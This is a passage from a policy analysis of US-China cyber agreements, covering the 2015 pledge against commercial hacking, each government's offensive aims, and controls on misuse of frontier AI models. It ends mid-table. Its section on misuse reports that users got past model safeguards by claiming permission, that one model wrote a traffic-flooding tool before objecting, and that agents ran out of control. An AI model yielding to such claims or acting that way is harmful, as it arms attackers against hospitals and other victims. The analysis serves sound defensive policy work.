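On September 25, 2015, during Xi's state visit to Washington, Presidents Obama and Xi announced that neither government would hack companies to steal secrets for its own businesses. This is the one specific promise the two countries have made to each other about hacking, and its record is the closest thing to a test of whether such promises hold.

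### What the pledge covered

The White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015) states that neither government will "conduct or knowingly support" hacking that steals companies' secrets in order to give other businesses or industries an edge over their competitors. To prove a breach, the United States would have to show that hackers took business information, that the Chinese government did it or knowingly supported it, and that the aim was to give some company an advantage.

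The last condition leaves out most espionage. A spy could still steal the plans of a fighter jet to learn how to shoot it down, and the pledge did not mention pre-positioning or disruption. *A New Old Threat*, an analysis by Segal and Laskai for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, points out that the pledge might not protect defense contractors or makers of technology with both civilian and military uses. The word "knowingly" also leaves room for a contractor that breaks in first and looks for a government buyer afterwards, as US prosecutors say i-Soon did.

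The United States had long called commercial theft unacceptable, so by its own account it gave up nothing in the pledge, but China would have to change its behavior.

The two governments set up more formal procedures for the pledge than they have so far for the AI talks of 2026. Ministers were to meet twice a year to review how well each side answered the other's requests for help with hacking cases, and a hotline was to handle disputes over those requests. China's Ministry of State Security and the FBI both took part in this dialogue, whereas trade officials lead the AI talks. The US Department of Homeland Security and China's Ministry of Public Security held rounds in December 2015 and June 2016, where they agreed on guidelines for requesting help and ran practice exercises, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. They also discussed setting up the hotline. But the agreement did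 not assign anyone to decide whether a particular theft had broken the pledge.

### The pressure before the pledge

In February 2013, the American security company Mandiant publicly traced years of corporate theft to Unit 61398 of the Chinese army. In May 2014, US prosecutors charged five of the unit's officers with hacking five companies and a labor union.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations* describes unusually good evidence of the hackers' purpose. One officer allegedly stole pipe designs from Westinghouse in 2010, while it was building four nuclear plants in China and negotiating the terms with a Chinese state-owned company. Another allegedly stole production data from the solar company SolarWorld, along with its lawyers' messages about a trade dispute. The unit also allegedly assigned an officer to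 do programming for a state-owned company, including a "secret" database of intelligence on the iron and steel industries. If that is true, the army was working directly for a business. No court has tested the allegations, because the officers never stood trial.

China summoned the American ambassador and suspended cooperation on cyber issues (Tandon, 2014, *US files first charges on hacking, infuriating China*). In April 2015, Obama signed an order that allowed sanctions on anyone who profited from stolen trade secrets. By the summer, press reports suggested that he was ready to use it against state-owned companies and senior officials just before Xi's visit. Beijing sent Meng Jianzhu, one of the Communist Party's highest-ranking officials, to negotiate.

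Attribution made the threat of sanctions possible, because a government has to name the people or companies it sanctions. But Mandiant's findings, published two and a half years before the pledge, had not been enough to produce one. The difference in 2015 was that Beijing had reason to expect a costly penalty. The two governments made the pledge even though they never agreed on who had hacked whom.

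### FireEye's count

The best public data on what happened next come from FireEye, the security company that had bought Mandiant. Its report *Redline Drawn* (2016) covers 72 groups that FireEye suspected of working from China or for Chinese state interests. FireEye found that these groups broke into victims' networks 262 times between early 2013 and mid-2016. Of these break-ins, 182 were into American networks and 80 were elsewhere.

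The analysts also counted how many of these intrusions were active each month. The number fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016).

Much of the decline came before the pledge, beginning more than a year earlier, in mid-2014. It was steepest in the summer of 2015, in the run-up to the summit, according to Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016). FireEye suspected that Beijing might have arranged the summer drop to avoid bad publicity during Xi's visit. The head of Cylance, a smaller security firm, also told Fortune (2015) a week before the summit that he had seen fewer apparently Chinese attacks for about six months.

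FireEye could count only the break-ins it detected, mostly in the networks of its customers and of companies that hired it after an intrusion. Intruders often go unnoticed for months, so the figures for early 2016 are probably too low. More importantly, the count includes every kind of break-in. If Chinese hackers had stopped stealing trade secrets and broken into forty defense contractors instead, the count would have been high even though China might have been keeping its word.

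FireEye's individual cases are hard to classify too. One group was inside an American technology company's systems from August 2015 to March 2016. It gathered files on navigation software and seemed to be preparing to send them out. Such software could be used in a missile or a commercial product. In 2016, Chinese groups hacked two American companies that had government contracts. A FireEye analyst told Reuters that the hackers might have been looking for military information, which the pledge allowed. A senior Obama administration official said the government was not yet ready to say that China was fully complying.

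### Why the hacking fell

Analysts have offered several reasons for the decline, and the dates help to sort them.

| Explanation | In its favor | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| The charges of May 2014 | The decline began soon afterwards | They named officers of only one army unit |
| The threat of sanctions | The steepest fall came as the threat grew | The decline was already a year old |
| Army reform | Merging units would interrupt their work | The main reorganization came on December 31, 2015 |
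| The anti-corruption campaign | It targeted officials who used state resources for themselves | No public evidence ties it to particular hacking groups |
| A move to better-hidden teams | Americans later accused the civilian spy agency of similar thefts | FireEye saw no coordinated change in the groups' methods |

American officials favored the first explanation. They told the *Washington Post* that the army had scaled back its commercial theft after the charges and had not substantially resumed it by November 2015, according to Roll Call's *Chinese Military Reduced American Hacks American After Indictments* (2015). These officials had an interest in crediting their own government's policy, but the timing supports their account. Some officials and analysts also saw evidence that the Ministry of State Security was still stealing commercial secrets on a significant scale, according to the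 Benton Institute's summary of the same story, *Following US indictments, Chinese military scaled back hacks on American industry*.

Segal and Laskai suggest that Beijing may already have planned to move espionage from the army's "relatively noisy" hackers to more skilled ones at the Ministry of State Security, which would free the army to prepare for war. If so, China won diplomatic credit for a change it wanted anyway. On this account, American attribution was good enough to push China to make its hackers harder to trace, but China still wanted the secrets.

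Chinese hackers also seem to have moved to other targets. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the Russian security company Kaspersky found that Chinese hacking of Russia's defense, nuclear and aviation industries nearly tripled in the first seven months of 2016. This is weak evidence of bad faith, because China had promised Russia nothing in the agreement and the pledge did not cover spying on foreign militaries.

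The Cipher Brief called the true level of hacking "virtually impossible" to know. Still, the army's thefts probably did fall, most likely because of a mixture of outside pressure and Chinese reform. Some of the hacking may have been worth little to Beijing. An officer who sold stolen designs for his own profit brought blame on the government. Xi had his own reasons to end that kind of theft, so a promise to stop it was easy to keep.

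### Evidence of a breach from 2017

In November 2017, US prosecutors charged three employees of Boyusec, a Chinese security company, with hacking Siemens, Moody's Analytics and Trimble, which develops satellite navigation technology. Because the defendants worked for a private firm, the case did not by itself show that the Chinese government had broken its promise.

The Office of the US Trade Representative went further in March 2018, concluding that China had violated the agreement. The finding came from an investigation of Chinese trade practices that helped to justify President Trump's tariffs. But in July the State Department would say only that it was "monitoring" China's adherence, according to Mitchell's *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage* (2018). FreightWaves' *USTR* reports that the trade office said later that year that the thefts had become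 more frequent and sophisticated since March. One of the office's examples was a security firm's finding that attacks on manufacturers had risen sharply, but such a rise is poor evidence of who ordered the attacks or why.

In November 2018, Rob Joyce of the NSA was asked whether China was violating the agreement. He replied, "We think they are", but added that the number of attacks had dropped dramatically since 2015, according to Reuters' *Is China violating anti-hacking agreement with the US?*. Bloomberg reported that he attributed the recent attempts to people in China and sometimes to the government itself. China could therefore have been stealing much less than in 2014 while still breaking the pledge, which banned all state-backed commercial theft.

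The most detailed accusation came on December 20, 2018, when US prosecutors charged Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong, two alleged members of a group called APT10. The group broke into companies that run other firms' computer systems and through them could reach their clients. Prosecutors counted 45 American companies and government agencies among the victims, according to Caixin Global's *U.S. Claim of Broad Spying Campaign Prompts Chinese Rebuke* (2018). The two men allegedly acted in association with the Ministry of State Security's Tianjin bureau in a campaign that ran for more than a decade, into 2018, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Hackers Associated With The Ministry Of State Security Charged*.

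Rod Rosenstein, the deputy attorney general, said this broke the 2015 commitment. In the speech published as *Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers*, he argued that the purpose was commercial because many recent targets worked in industries that China had chosen to promote under its "Made in China 2025" plan. That inference is reasonable, and stealing from mining companies, which were also among the victims, has no obvious military purpose. But the evidence is weaker than it was in 2014. Rosenstein did not name a Chinese company that had received any of the files, and the pledge did not prohibit spying on the government agencies among the victims. The secretaries of state and homeland security said only that they were "concerned" that the operation violated the pledge.

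The next day, China's Foreign Ministry spokeswoman, Hua Chunying, said that the Americans had invented the accusation, that her government had never taken part in or supported the theft of commercial secrets, and that the United States itself spied on foreign governments, companies and individuals on a large scale (Xinhua's *China firmly opposes groundless accusations on cybersecurity issue* (2018)). She did not claim that China had a right to steal commercial secrets, and she did not renounce the pledge.

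China also made similar promises to Britain, Canada and Australia, and the G20 adopted a version of the pledge in November 2015. When Britain joined the accusations against APT10, its foreign secretary could point to China's commitments to Britain and the G20 (The Jakarta Post, 2018). The pledge gave other governments a standard to cite, even if China was no longer meeting it.

By 2018, the United States could name individual hackers and the security bureau behind them, so attribution was not the main weakness. Segal and Laskai offer two explanations for the return to commercial hacking, both about Beijing's intent. Beijing may never have meant to stop, or it may have decided that the pledge was no longer worth keeping as relations worsened. APT10's long campaign and the 2015 reports about the Ministry of State Security support the first explanation. The second better explains why American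 officials saw an increase around 2018.

American policy may have made that increase more likely. Washington's tariffs punished China for subsidies and other industrial policies as well as hacking, so giving up hacking would not have ended them, and Beijing had less reason to comply. The sanctions that seem to have worried Beijing in 2015 were better targeted, because they would have hit the companies that used stolen secrets. In late 2018, Segal and Laskai were still urging Washington to impose them.

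### A rule about the tool instead of the purpose

Whether a theft violated the 2015 pledge depended on its purpose. FireEye could usually infer the purpose from the target and the data taken. For data such as navigation technology, though, its analysts said they could not be sure without knowing who ultimately used it. That use can leave traces outside the victim's network. A stolen design may appear in a rival's product years later, or an investigator may find a database that an army unit built for a steel company.

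A rule on AI hacking might instead depend on which tool the intruder used. Suppose the two governments promised not to send AI agents into each other's power grids. Engineers at an Ohio utility could recover every command an intruder ran and still not know whether a model, a person or an ordinary script had chosen them. High speed would suggest automation, but scripts are fast too. If the model was hosted, its provider might have records of its use, but a spy agency could run an open-weight model on its own computers and say that a person had done the work.

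Later events would not help much either, because a stolen turbine design is the same file whether a person or an AI agent copied it. A new ban on commercial theft by AI agents would therefore be harder to enforce than the 2015 pledge, since Washington would have to prove both the theft's commercial purpose and the use of an AI agent. The 2015 pledge already forbids such theft, whatever tool the thief uses.

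## What each government wants to keep doing

The 2015 pledge required China to stop something the United States said it did not do itself, while a rule on AI hacking would require both governments to limit operations they value.

There is more direct evidence of American aims than of Chinese ones. American officials publicly describe their doctrine and part of their budget. China denies hacking other countries, so most accounts of its aims come from American officials and analysts, some of whom need to justify their budgets.

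### American spying and "persistent engagement"

The United States spies on China through computer networks and shows no sign of wanting to stop. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked documents describing how the agency had broken into servers at the headquarters of Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company.

General Joshua Rudd now runs both the NSA and Cyber Command, the US military's hacking force. Rudd (2026), in *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd*, told senators that this dual role lets him make and carry out decisions "at the speed of war". The dual role also gives Beijing reason to fear that Cyber Command could attack through any opening the NSA finds for spying.

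Cyber Command follows a doctrine called persistent engagement. Its theorists argue in Lawfare that the technology pushes states to exploit each other's weaknesses constantly, and that a state that waits gives its rivals the advantage. American operators therefore try to work inside rivals' networks continuously to disrupt attacks before they reach the United States. The Pentagon calls this "defend forward".

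Cyber Command carried out more than 8,000 missions in 2025 and expects to exceed that in 2026, according to Nextgov's *Cyber Command carried out over 8,000 missions in 2025, director says* (2026). The total is a poor measure of how often the command hacks China, because it includes defensive work. In more than two dozen of the missions, the command searched for intruders in other countries' networks with the host governments' consent.

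Persistent engagement leaves little room for a general ban on break-ins, but according to a War on the Rocks review of its theorists' work, they think rivals who keep hacking each other reach a tacit understanding of what is acceptable. The record with China is discouraging. *The Cyber Gap*, a September 2026 Council on Foreign Relations report by Ferren, Segal and Doshi, finds that American operations have disrupted individual Chinese campaigns without seriously reducing China's capacity, and that attempts at deterrence have not changed its behavior.

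They still want more offensive operations against Chinese hackers, along with sanctions and better defenses. None of the four pillars of their plan is an agreement with Beijing. Ferren is more doubtful about offense in *The Trump Administration’s Cyber Strategy Fundamentally Misunderstands China’s Threat*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations. He argues that methods that work against terrorists and criminals will not work against China, because hacking serves its core interests. If he is right, American operations can make Chinese hacking harder but probably won't persuade Beijing to give it up.

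### The American strategy of 2026

The White House's *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (2026) promises to use the "full suite" of defensive and offensive operations and to give private companies incentives to disrupt hostile networks. The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026) describes its posture as more aggressive. Katherine Sutton, the Pentagon's head of cyber policy, told Congress in April that a purely defensive posture was "no longer sufficient" (Sutton (2026)). By September, she was saying that demand for cyber operations far exceeded supply and that these operations gave leaders options "below the level of armed conflict" (Otto (2026), *Pentagon cyber chief*).

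The administration also takes public credit for past operations. Trump said a cyberattack caused power cuts during the American raid that seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Experts told CyberScoop that the physical attacks alone could explain them. Whatever the cause, a president who boasts of such an attack is unlikely to renounce attacks of this kind altogether, but he could still promise not to use them in peacetime.

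In August, the White House went further and authorized cyber companies to strike foreign targets, according to *As warfare becomes engineering, the era of the digital mercenary dawns* (Tucker, 2026). The Congressional Research Service had asked in March how the government would vet such companies and who would approve their targets. The answers matter for a deal with China because a company that chose its own targets would create a problem for Washington like the one that i-Soon, the Chinese hacking contractor, poses for Beijing.

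AI is a growing part of these plans. The White House strategy calls for AI agents that can "securely scale network defense and disruption". Matishak (2026), in *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role*, reports that Cyber Command asked for $5 million for AI in cyber operations in fiscal 2026 and $138 million for fiscal 2027. The 2027 request is small compared with the nearly $4 billion that Cyber Command controls. The budget documents emphasize detecting malicious activity and responding quickly, but Rudd's list of uses also includes "exploitation", which normally means getting into other people's systems.

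The Business Times reported from the September summit that Trump also wants AI companies to develop the technology without restrictions so that the US keeps its lead. He may therefore resist any rule that slows American companies, even if it slows Chinese companies just as much.

### Salt Typhoon and Chinese espionage

The best-known recent case of Chinese espionage is Salt Typhoon, the campaign against American phone companies that became public in 2024. The hackers reached call records and the systems that carry out court-ordered wiretaps, which could show Beijing whom American investigators were watching. Two years later, the United States can't say with confidence that the intruders are gone, according to CSIS's *Why China Is Now a Peer Competitor to the United States*. China denies responsibility.

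By the usual standards of statecraft, Salt Typhoon is spying of a kind the NSA also does. CSIS describes it as an intelligence operation. But Sutton told Congress that both Salt Typhoon and Volt Typhoon, the group found in American infrastructure, were preparing to cause disruption. Both descriptions could be correct, because an intruder who can copy calls from a phone network may also be able to shut part of it down. If the two governments banned pre-positioning but not espionage, they would have to decide which description applied.

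Ferren adds that stolen designs help China become self-sufficient in technology. American export controls probably make those designs more valuable, since China can't buy some of the products. Washington's effort to stay ahead in AI may therefore weaken the 2015 pledge against commercial theft.

### Preparing for a war over Taiwan

China claims Taiwan and has not ruled out taking it by force. The United States arms the island and might defend it. In Sutton's account, Chinese access to American infrastructure would let Beijing disrupt military logistics and delay deployments in a war over Taiwan. That access could be China's cheapest way to keep American forces at a distance, and without it China would have to rely more on missiles and ships.

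China's published doctrine is consistent with this. An analysis in The Republic of Agora (2025) cites the country's 2015 military strategy, which discusses winning "informationised wars", and argues that Beijing wants an information advantage before it uses force. Hacking could also be useful without a war. Organizers of an American exercise on Taiwan warned about attacks that disrupt civilian services and pressure Taipei without starting open conflict, according to DiMolfetta's *Recent Taiwan simulation highlights US cyberdefense gaps against China, experts warn* (2026).

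The United States is preparing for the same war. Rudd told senators that Cyber Command has a vital role in supporting American forces in "Pacific-area contingencies". In February 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that the Pentagon was talking to leading AI companies about automated scouting of China's power grids and other sensitive networks, according to OODA Loop's *Pentagon moves to build AI tools for China cyber operations*. China protested and promised protective measures, according to a summary in the OECD's *China Raises Concerns Over US Plans for AI-Powered Cyber Operations* (2026).

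The newspaper described talks about tools, which is much weaker evidence than Volt Typhoon's years of documented access. But scouting a grid is the first step toward getting into it, so a Chinese official who read the report would have little reason to think Washington wanted both countries to leave power grids alone.

### Control of networks, global rules and open models

Beijing insists that each government has the right to control the networks on its territory, and it uses that control to censor what people read at home. A promise against "interference" in each other's networks would appeal to China if it also covered foreign news or tools for getting around censorship. The White House strategy, by contrast, calls for countering surveillance technology and working to "frustrate the spread" of foreign AI platforms that censor their users. The two governments are therefore more likely to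 agree on a promise that covers only break-ins and damage, not content.

China supports international rules on AI much more warmly than the United States does. In July 2026, it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none a major Western democracy (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). It presents the body to developing countries as a way to share AI that a few American companies would otherwise dominate. Supporting such rules has not constrained China's hackers so far, because a general commitment to human control of AI does not restrict what an intelligence agency may break into.

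Open-weight models are part of the same appeal, and there is also a security argument for them. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the UN Security Council that his team had tried to use closed American models against OpenAI's runaway agents, but the models' safeguards blocked the work. The team used an open Chinese model instead. One incident can't show whether open models help defenders more than attackers, but it gives Beijing a respectable reason, besides the commercial one, to refuse limits on releasing them.

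### What AI adds to the temptation

The case for mutual restraint depends on what each government thinks it gains and loses from hacking. Suppose each gains 4 units from access to the other's networks and loses 6 from the other's access to its own. If both hack, each ends up with −2. If neither does, each has 0. Both would therefore prefer a mutual promise not to hack, provided it held, although either would do better still by cheating alone, which brings 4. Doubt about whether the other side would comply stands in the way, and better tracing of attacks could help.

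Now suppose one government expects AI to raise the value of its own access to 8, while its losses stay at 6. It gains 2 when both governments hack and nothing when neither does, so it would reject the promise even if it could trace every attack.

American officials tend to talk as if AI had put them in this stronger position. Sutton told Congress that "first movers" in AI would gain an advantage over "fast followers". *The Cyber Gap* describes a position closer to the weaker one, with badly exposed infrastructure and a lead in AI of only months. Once China has similar agents, America's losses will rise too. A lead of a few months is a poor reason to reject a promise meant to last for years, but it may tempt officials to use their advantage while they have it.

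Less is known about Chinese expectations. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of requests to suppliers that China's army published in 2023 and 2024, including some on cyber operations. These requests show what officers want to buy, but not whether it works or how they would use it. A government that expects to catch up would also have reason to avoid a rule that preserved its rival's lead.

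*Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) argues that a victim has trouble telling espionage from preparation for an attack, so neither side could easily prove that it was holding back. If the United States withdrew from a Chinese power grid, it could give Beijing a list of the accounts it had used as evidence. Beijing would learn some American methods but still wonder whether the list was complete.

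AI agents may make such a withdrawal less reassuring, because a government could send in new agents later. But if agents become good enough to break in quickly when a crisis starts, access gained years in advance becomes less valuable, and the two governments might give it up more easily. Current tests don't show which effect would be stronger, since well-defended networks still stop many agents.

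### Chips and copied models

Other disputes also affect what each government will agree to. On November 16, 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on AI chip exports. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the new rule restricts sales to third-party data centers in countries under an American arms embargo, including China, and requires licenses for five more countries. These are Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, where Washington sees a high risk that chips will be diverted to China, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion": Chinese foreign ministry* (2026). The rule is also meant to stop Chinese companies from using restricted chips remotely.

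Guo Jiakun, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, said the restrictions went against understandings the two sides had reached, and promised "necessary measures". Looser chip controls had been one of Xi's main requests in September, according to Roytburg. From Beijing's point of view, Washington is asking for cooperation on AI safety while trying to keep China behind in AI. Some American officials may see chip controls as a substitute for an agreement, because a country with fewer chips can run fewer agents.

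The administration is divided over chip sales, according to Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026). The new rule did not stop the two presidents from discussing AI in Shenzhen, so the chip dispute seems more likely to limit what they agree on than to end the talks.

The other dispute is about distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. In July 2026, Trump's adviser Michael Kratsios accused the Beijing company Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). A White House official also said Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips to build Kimi K3, a claim Nvidia's chief executive disputed (Stan, 2026, *White House*). China rejected the distillation charge and said its AI industry had progressed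 independently (The News International, 2026, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*).

Even if Kratsios is right, distillation would not clearly violate the 2015 pledge. A customer who sends questions to a hosted model and keeps the answers may violate the provider's terms without hacking into its systems. The pledge also binds governments, and Kratsios accused a company. But the accusation makes a technical exchange harder. To compare how well their models can hack, the two sides would have to discuss how they test those models, and American officials may worry about what else Chinese labs would learn.

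### The argument over whether to talk

Opinions in Washington on the AI talks do not follow party lines. Semafor asked three senators about them after the Beijing summit in May. James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, supported the administration because he thought the two leading countries in AI needed to discuss "some kind of international agreement". Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat and former diplomat, was open to talks but wanted to see the details. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, doubted that China was a trustworthy partner and thought intellectual property theft was likely.

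Jeannette Chu, a former American export control official in Beijing, argued that talks show Washington where Chinese AI is going and help it understand China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Her argument is a reply to Americans who think that only China would benefit from talks. It would also confirm the suspicions of Chinese officials who think the United States wants talks in order to spy.

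Blumenthal's objection is strongest against sharing models or test details. It is weaker against a promise not to damage hospitals, because neither side would have to hand over technology, but Blumenthal could still ask how Washington would know that China was keeping that promise.

Chinese experts writing around the May summit mostly favored narrow cooperation. aisafetychina, in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter by the Beijing organization Concordia AI, summarizes several of their articles:

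- Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic". She worries that one side could misread a malfunctioning AI system as a deliberate attack, and suggests joint or parallel exercises.
- Her colleague Sun Chenghao wants mutually acceptable red lines, starting from the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons.
- Cai Cuihong of Fudan University includes cyberattacks and the protection of critical infrastructure among the subjects for talks. She insists on reciprocity, and says that China would not accept risk assessments defined by the United States alone. She also warns against using AI security as an excuse to restrict open models.
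- The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank with links to the Ministry of State Security, argues that only China and the United States have the resources to lead the world toward effective rules.

Cai comes closest to proposing a rule on AI hacking. In the newsletter's summary, none of the four suggests that China should stop spying or give up access to American infrastructure. Their views are not official policy. They and the more cautious Americans could probably agree on an agenda, but Cai's demand for reciprocity would be hard to reconcile with Chris McGuire's proposal that China accept tighter constraints than the United States.

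### Aims that leave room for a promise

| Aim | Who holds it | Effect on a promise |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing other governments' secrets | Both | Rules out a ban on espionage |
| Disrupting hackers inside their own networks | The United States, as stated doctrine | Rules out a ban on all break-ins |
| Slowing the other's forces in a war over Taiwan | Both, on the available evidence | Rules out a ban on preparing attacks on military targets |
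| Leading in AI, or catching up and spreading open models | The United States and China respectively | Rules out strict limits on building or releasing models |
| Keeping disruption as a wartime weapon | Both | Allows a ban on damaging civilian services in peacetime |
| Acquiring foreign technology | China | Allows a ban on commercial theft at most, with a strong temptation to cheat |
| Keeping people in charge of their own agents | Both | Allows a rule that a person must approve any destructive attack |
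| Avoiding a war over a misread intrusion | Both | Shared; supports warnings and crisis talks |
| Stopping criminals and runaway agents | Both | Shared; supports practical cooperation |

A promise to stay out of power grids falls between these groups. American bases and ports draw much of their electricity from civilian networks, so a Chinese planner who wants to delay a deployment has a reason to have access to an ordinary electricity company's network. An American planner has similar reasons to look at the grid around a Chinese naval base. The two governments might be more willing to leave hospitals and water treatment plants alone, although some of those serve bases too.

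Better attribution would help most with narrow promises, such as a peacetime ban on damaging civilian services. Each government might accept these if it could tell whether the other was complying.

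## Keeping frontier models from criminals and other rogue users

Stopping criminals would not require either government to give up an operation it values, and both countries already have victims, sometimes of the same attack. In November 2023, the ransomware gang LockBit hit the New York brokerage of the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China, a state-owned bank. The brokerage handles trades in US government debt, and Bloomberg reported that it had to send settlement details across Manhattan on a USB stick.

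By May 2026, when Bessent proposed his protocol on non-state actors, officials feared that criminals or terrorists would use Anthropic's Mythos to disrupt financial markets (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University counts the spread of attack capabilities to non-state actors among the most pressing AI risks, according to aisafetychina. With fewer unknown attackers, each government would also be less likely to wrongly blame the other for an attack.

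The security company CrowdStrike counted 89% more attacks by AI-using adversaries in 2025 than in 2024, according to NTD's *China Steals AI Capabilities It Can’t Build, Cybersecurity Firm Says*. CrowdStrike found that AI mostly sped up known methods. Some of the increase may have occurred because investigators got better at recognizing when attackers use AI.

### Restricted release

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in software and that it would not release the model publicly. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to a small group of organizations that maintain critical software, so they could fix the flaws before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic later added about 150 organizations in more than fifteen countries. As of July, none of the participants was Chinese, and Amodei had refused a Chinese think tank's request for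 access, according to MacCarthy and Schonander.

Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release. It then released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards, on June 9. Fable hands risky requests to weaker models, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Three days later, the US government restricted foreign access to both models after reports of a way around Fable's cyber safeguards (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic withdrew Fable until the government lifted the order.

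The newest pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, are still the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Only safeguards keep the public from using its full hacking abilities.

Anthropic also offers limited access to Mythos. Since August, business customers have been able to have it scan their own code and list flaws and suggested patches, but they cannot give it other instructions. Anthropic argues in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that the riskiest behavior occurs when a user has direct access to a model. Some risk remains, because a list of flaws is as useful to a thief as to the owner of the code.

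Restricting a model's release keeps a new capability from nearly all criminals, but only for the months it takes downloadable models to catch up. Defenders waste that time if they don't install security patches.

Chinese organizations get little of that head start directly. Triolo calls access for them "politically radioactive" in Washington, and MacCarthy and Schonander would leave it off the agenda. But some of the benefit reaches China indirectly. Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits for securing open-source software, and hospitals in Wuhan and Ohio that run the same program can install the same patch.

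### Identity checks

Mythos is available only to organizations that Anthropic has vetted. This should stop people who would otherwise just sign up with a credit card, but an impostor who can pass a job interview under a false name can probably pass a customer check too. In June 2025, US prosecutors said that North Koreans using stolen or false identities had got remote jobs at more than 100 American companies.

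Resellers are another weakness. In July 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a Chinese-speaking hacker based in Zhuhai, in southern China, who reached Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding tools through a third-party service that made the requests harder to trace. Neither company sells to users in mainland China, so law-abiding Chinese programmers use such services too. A ban on a whole country therefore leads hackers and a much larger group of ordinary customers to use the same resellers.

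### Watching for misuse

Providers train their models to refuse harmful requests, and they run software that looks for signs of an attack. They also keep records. Anthropic, for example, stores Mythos prompts and answers for 30 days by default.

Researchers at Talos, the threat intelligence team of the American company Cisco, studied logs that hackers had left on machines running AI tools. They found that safeguards gave little protection on any platform, and that users could often get past them just by claiming to have permission. One model objected to a user who was building a tool to flood websites with traffic, but only after it had written the basic tool. Another user gave up on a model that refused and finished the job with an uncensored one.

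The Zhuhai case is more encouraging. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had blocked requests that broke its rules, and that it had disabled an account it believes belonged to the same campaign before Unit 42 got in touch. But Unit 42 thinks such controls probably led the hacker to choose DeepSeek, a Chinese model with fewer restrictions, for automated attacks.

Safeguards may do the most good against beginners, who gain the most new power from AI and can't finish a malicious tool alone if the model refuses halfway through. Talos found that novices could build such tools with AI but struggled to improve them, while skilled users built very effective ones.

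Stricter safeguards would further hinder defenders, who need to study the same attacks. After American models refused to help, Hugging Face used a Chinese one, which The Stack identified as GLM-5.2. Hugging Face ran it on its own servers, so the attack data and the stolen credentials never left its systems.

### Bans and shared warnings

In August 2025, Anthropic reported that it had banned a criminal who used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organizations, including hospitals and emergency services. Some ransom demands exceeded $500,000. In October 2025, OpenAI said it had disrupted more than 40 networks of abusive users since February 2024, though many ran scams or influence campaigns and did no hacking. Over a single year, Anthropic banned the 832 accounts covered in Guru and colleagues' study.

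These numbers show that the companies look for abuse, but not how many attackers they missed or how many came back under another name. A ban also usually comes after at least some of the damage is done, as it did for the 17 organizations.

A user banned by one provider can move to another, which won't know about the ban unless someone shares a warning. In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to exchange information about threats and weaknesses. Security companies have had similar arrangements for years. Unit 42, for example, shared its findings on the Zhuhai hacker with the other members of one such group, the Cyber Threat Alliance. But no Chinese developer had joined the Forum's agreement when it was announced, so if a hacker moved from OpenAI to DeepSeek, DeepSeek probably wouldn't receive a warning.

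### Protecting the model files

All of these controls are useless if a criminal steals the weights. In 2024, RAND counted 38 ways to do that, from bribing an employee to breaking into the building. One defense is to limit how fast data can leave the company's network. The Stack reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights. A closed model of that size, stored at one byte per parameter, would take up 2.8 terabytes. Copying it at one megabyte per second would take about 32 days, which would give the security team time to notice.

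Anthropic introduced limits of this kind in May 2025, as part of a security standard meant to keep out criminal gangs. It did not claim that the standard would stop the most capable state hackers. The two governments' interests also diverge on theft by states. Both would suffer if a gang put Mythos online, but a Chinese intelligence agency might want a copy for its own use.

### Arrests

Of these controls, only an arrest stops the person rather than the account. In late November 2023, police from Hangzhou, China, arrested four people over a ransomware attack on a local company. According to Chinese state media, the suspects admitted using ChatGPT to improve their program, so the police had caught people misusing an American product that OpenAI doesn't offer in China.

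Arrests are much harder across borders. The United States and China have no extradition treaty, and each may want custody of the same suspect. In October 2025, US prosecutors charged Chen Zhi, the Chinese-born head of a Cambodian conglomerate, over scam compounds and moved to seize about $15 billion in bitcoin. In November, China's CVERC suggested that American state hackers had originally stolen the coins from him. Cambodia arrested Chen in January 2026 and sent him to China.

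### Chinese rules and safeguards

China regulates AI services more heavily than the United States does, mostly through rules that are older than the current wave of AI-run attacks.

| Chinese rule | What it requires | Main gap for hacking |
|---|---|---|
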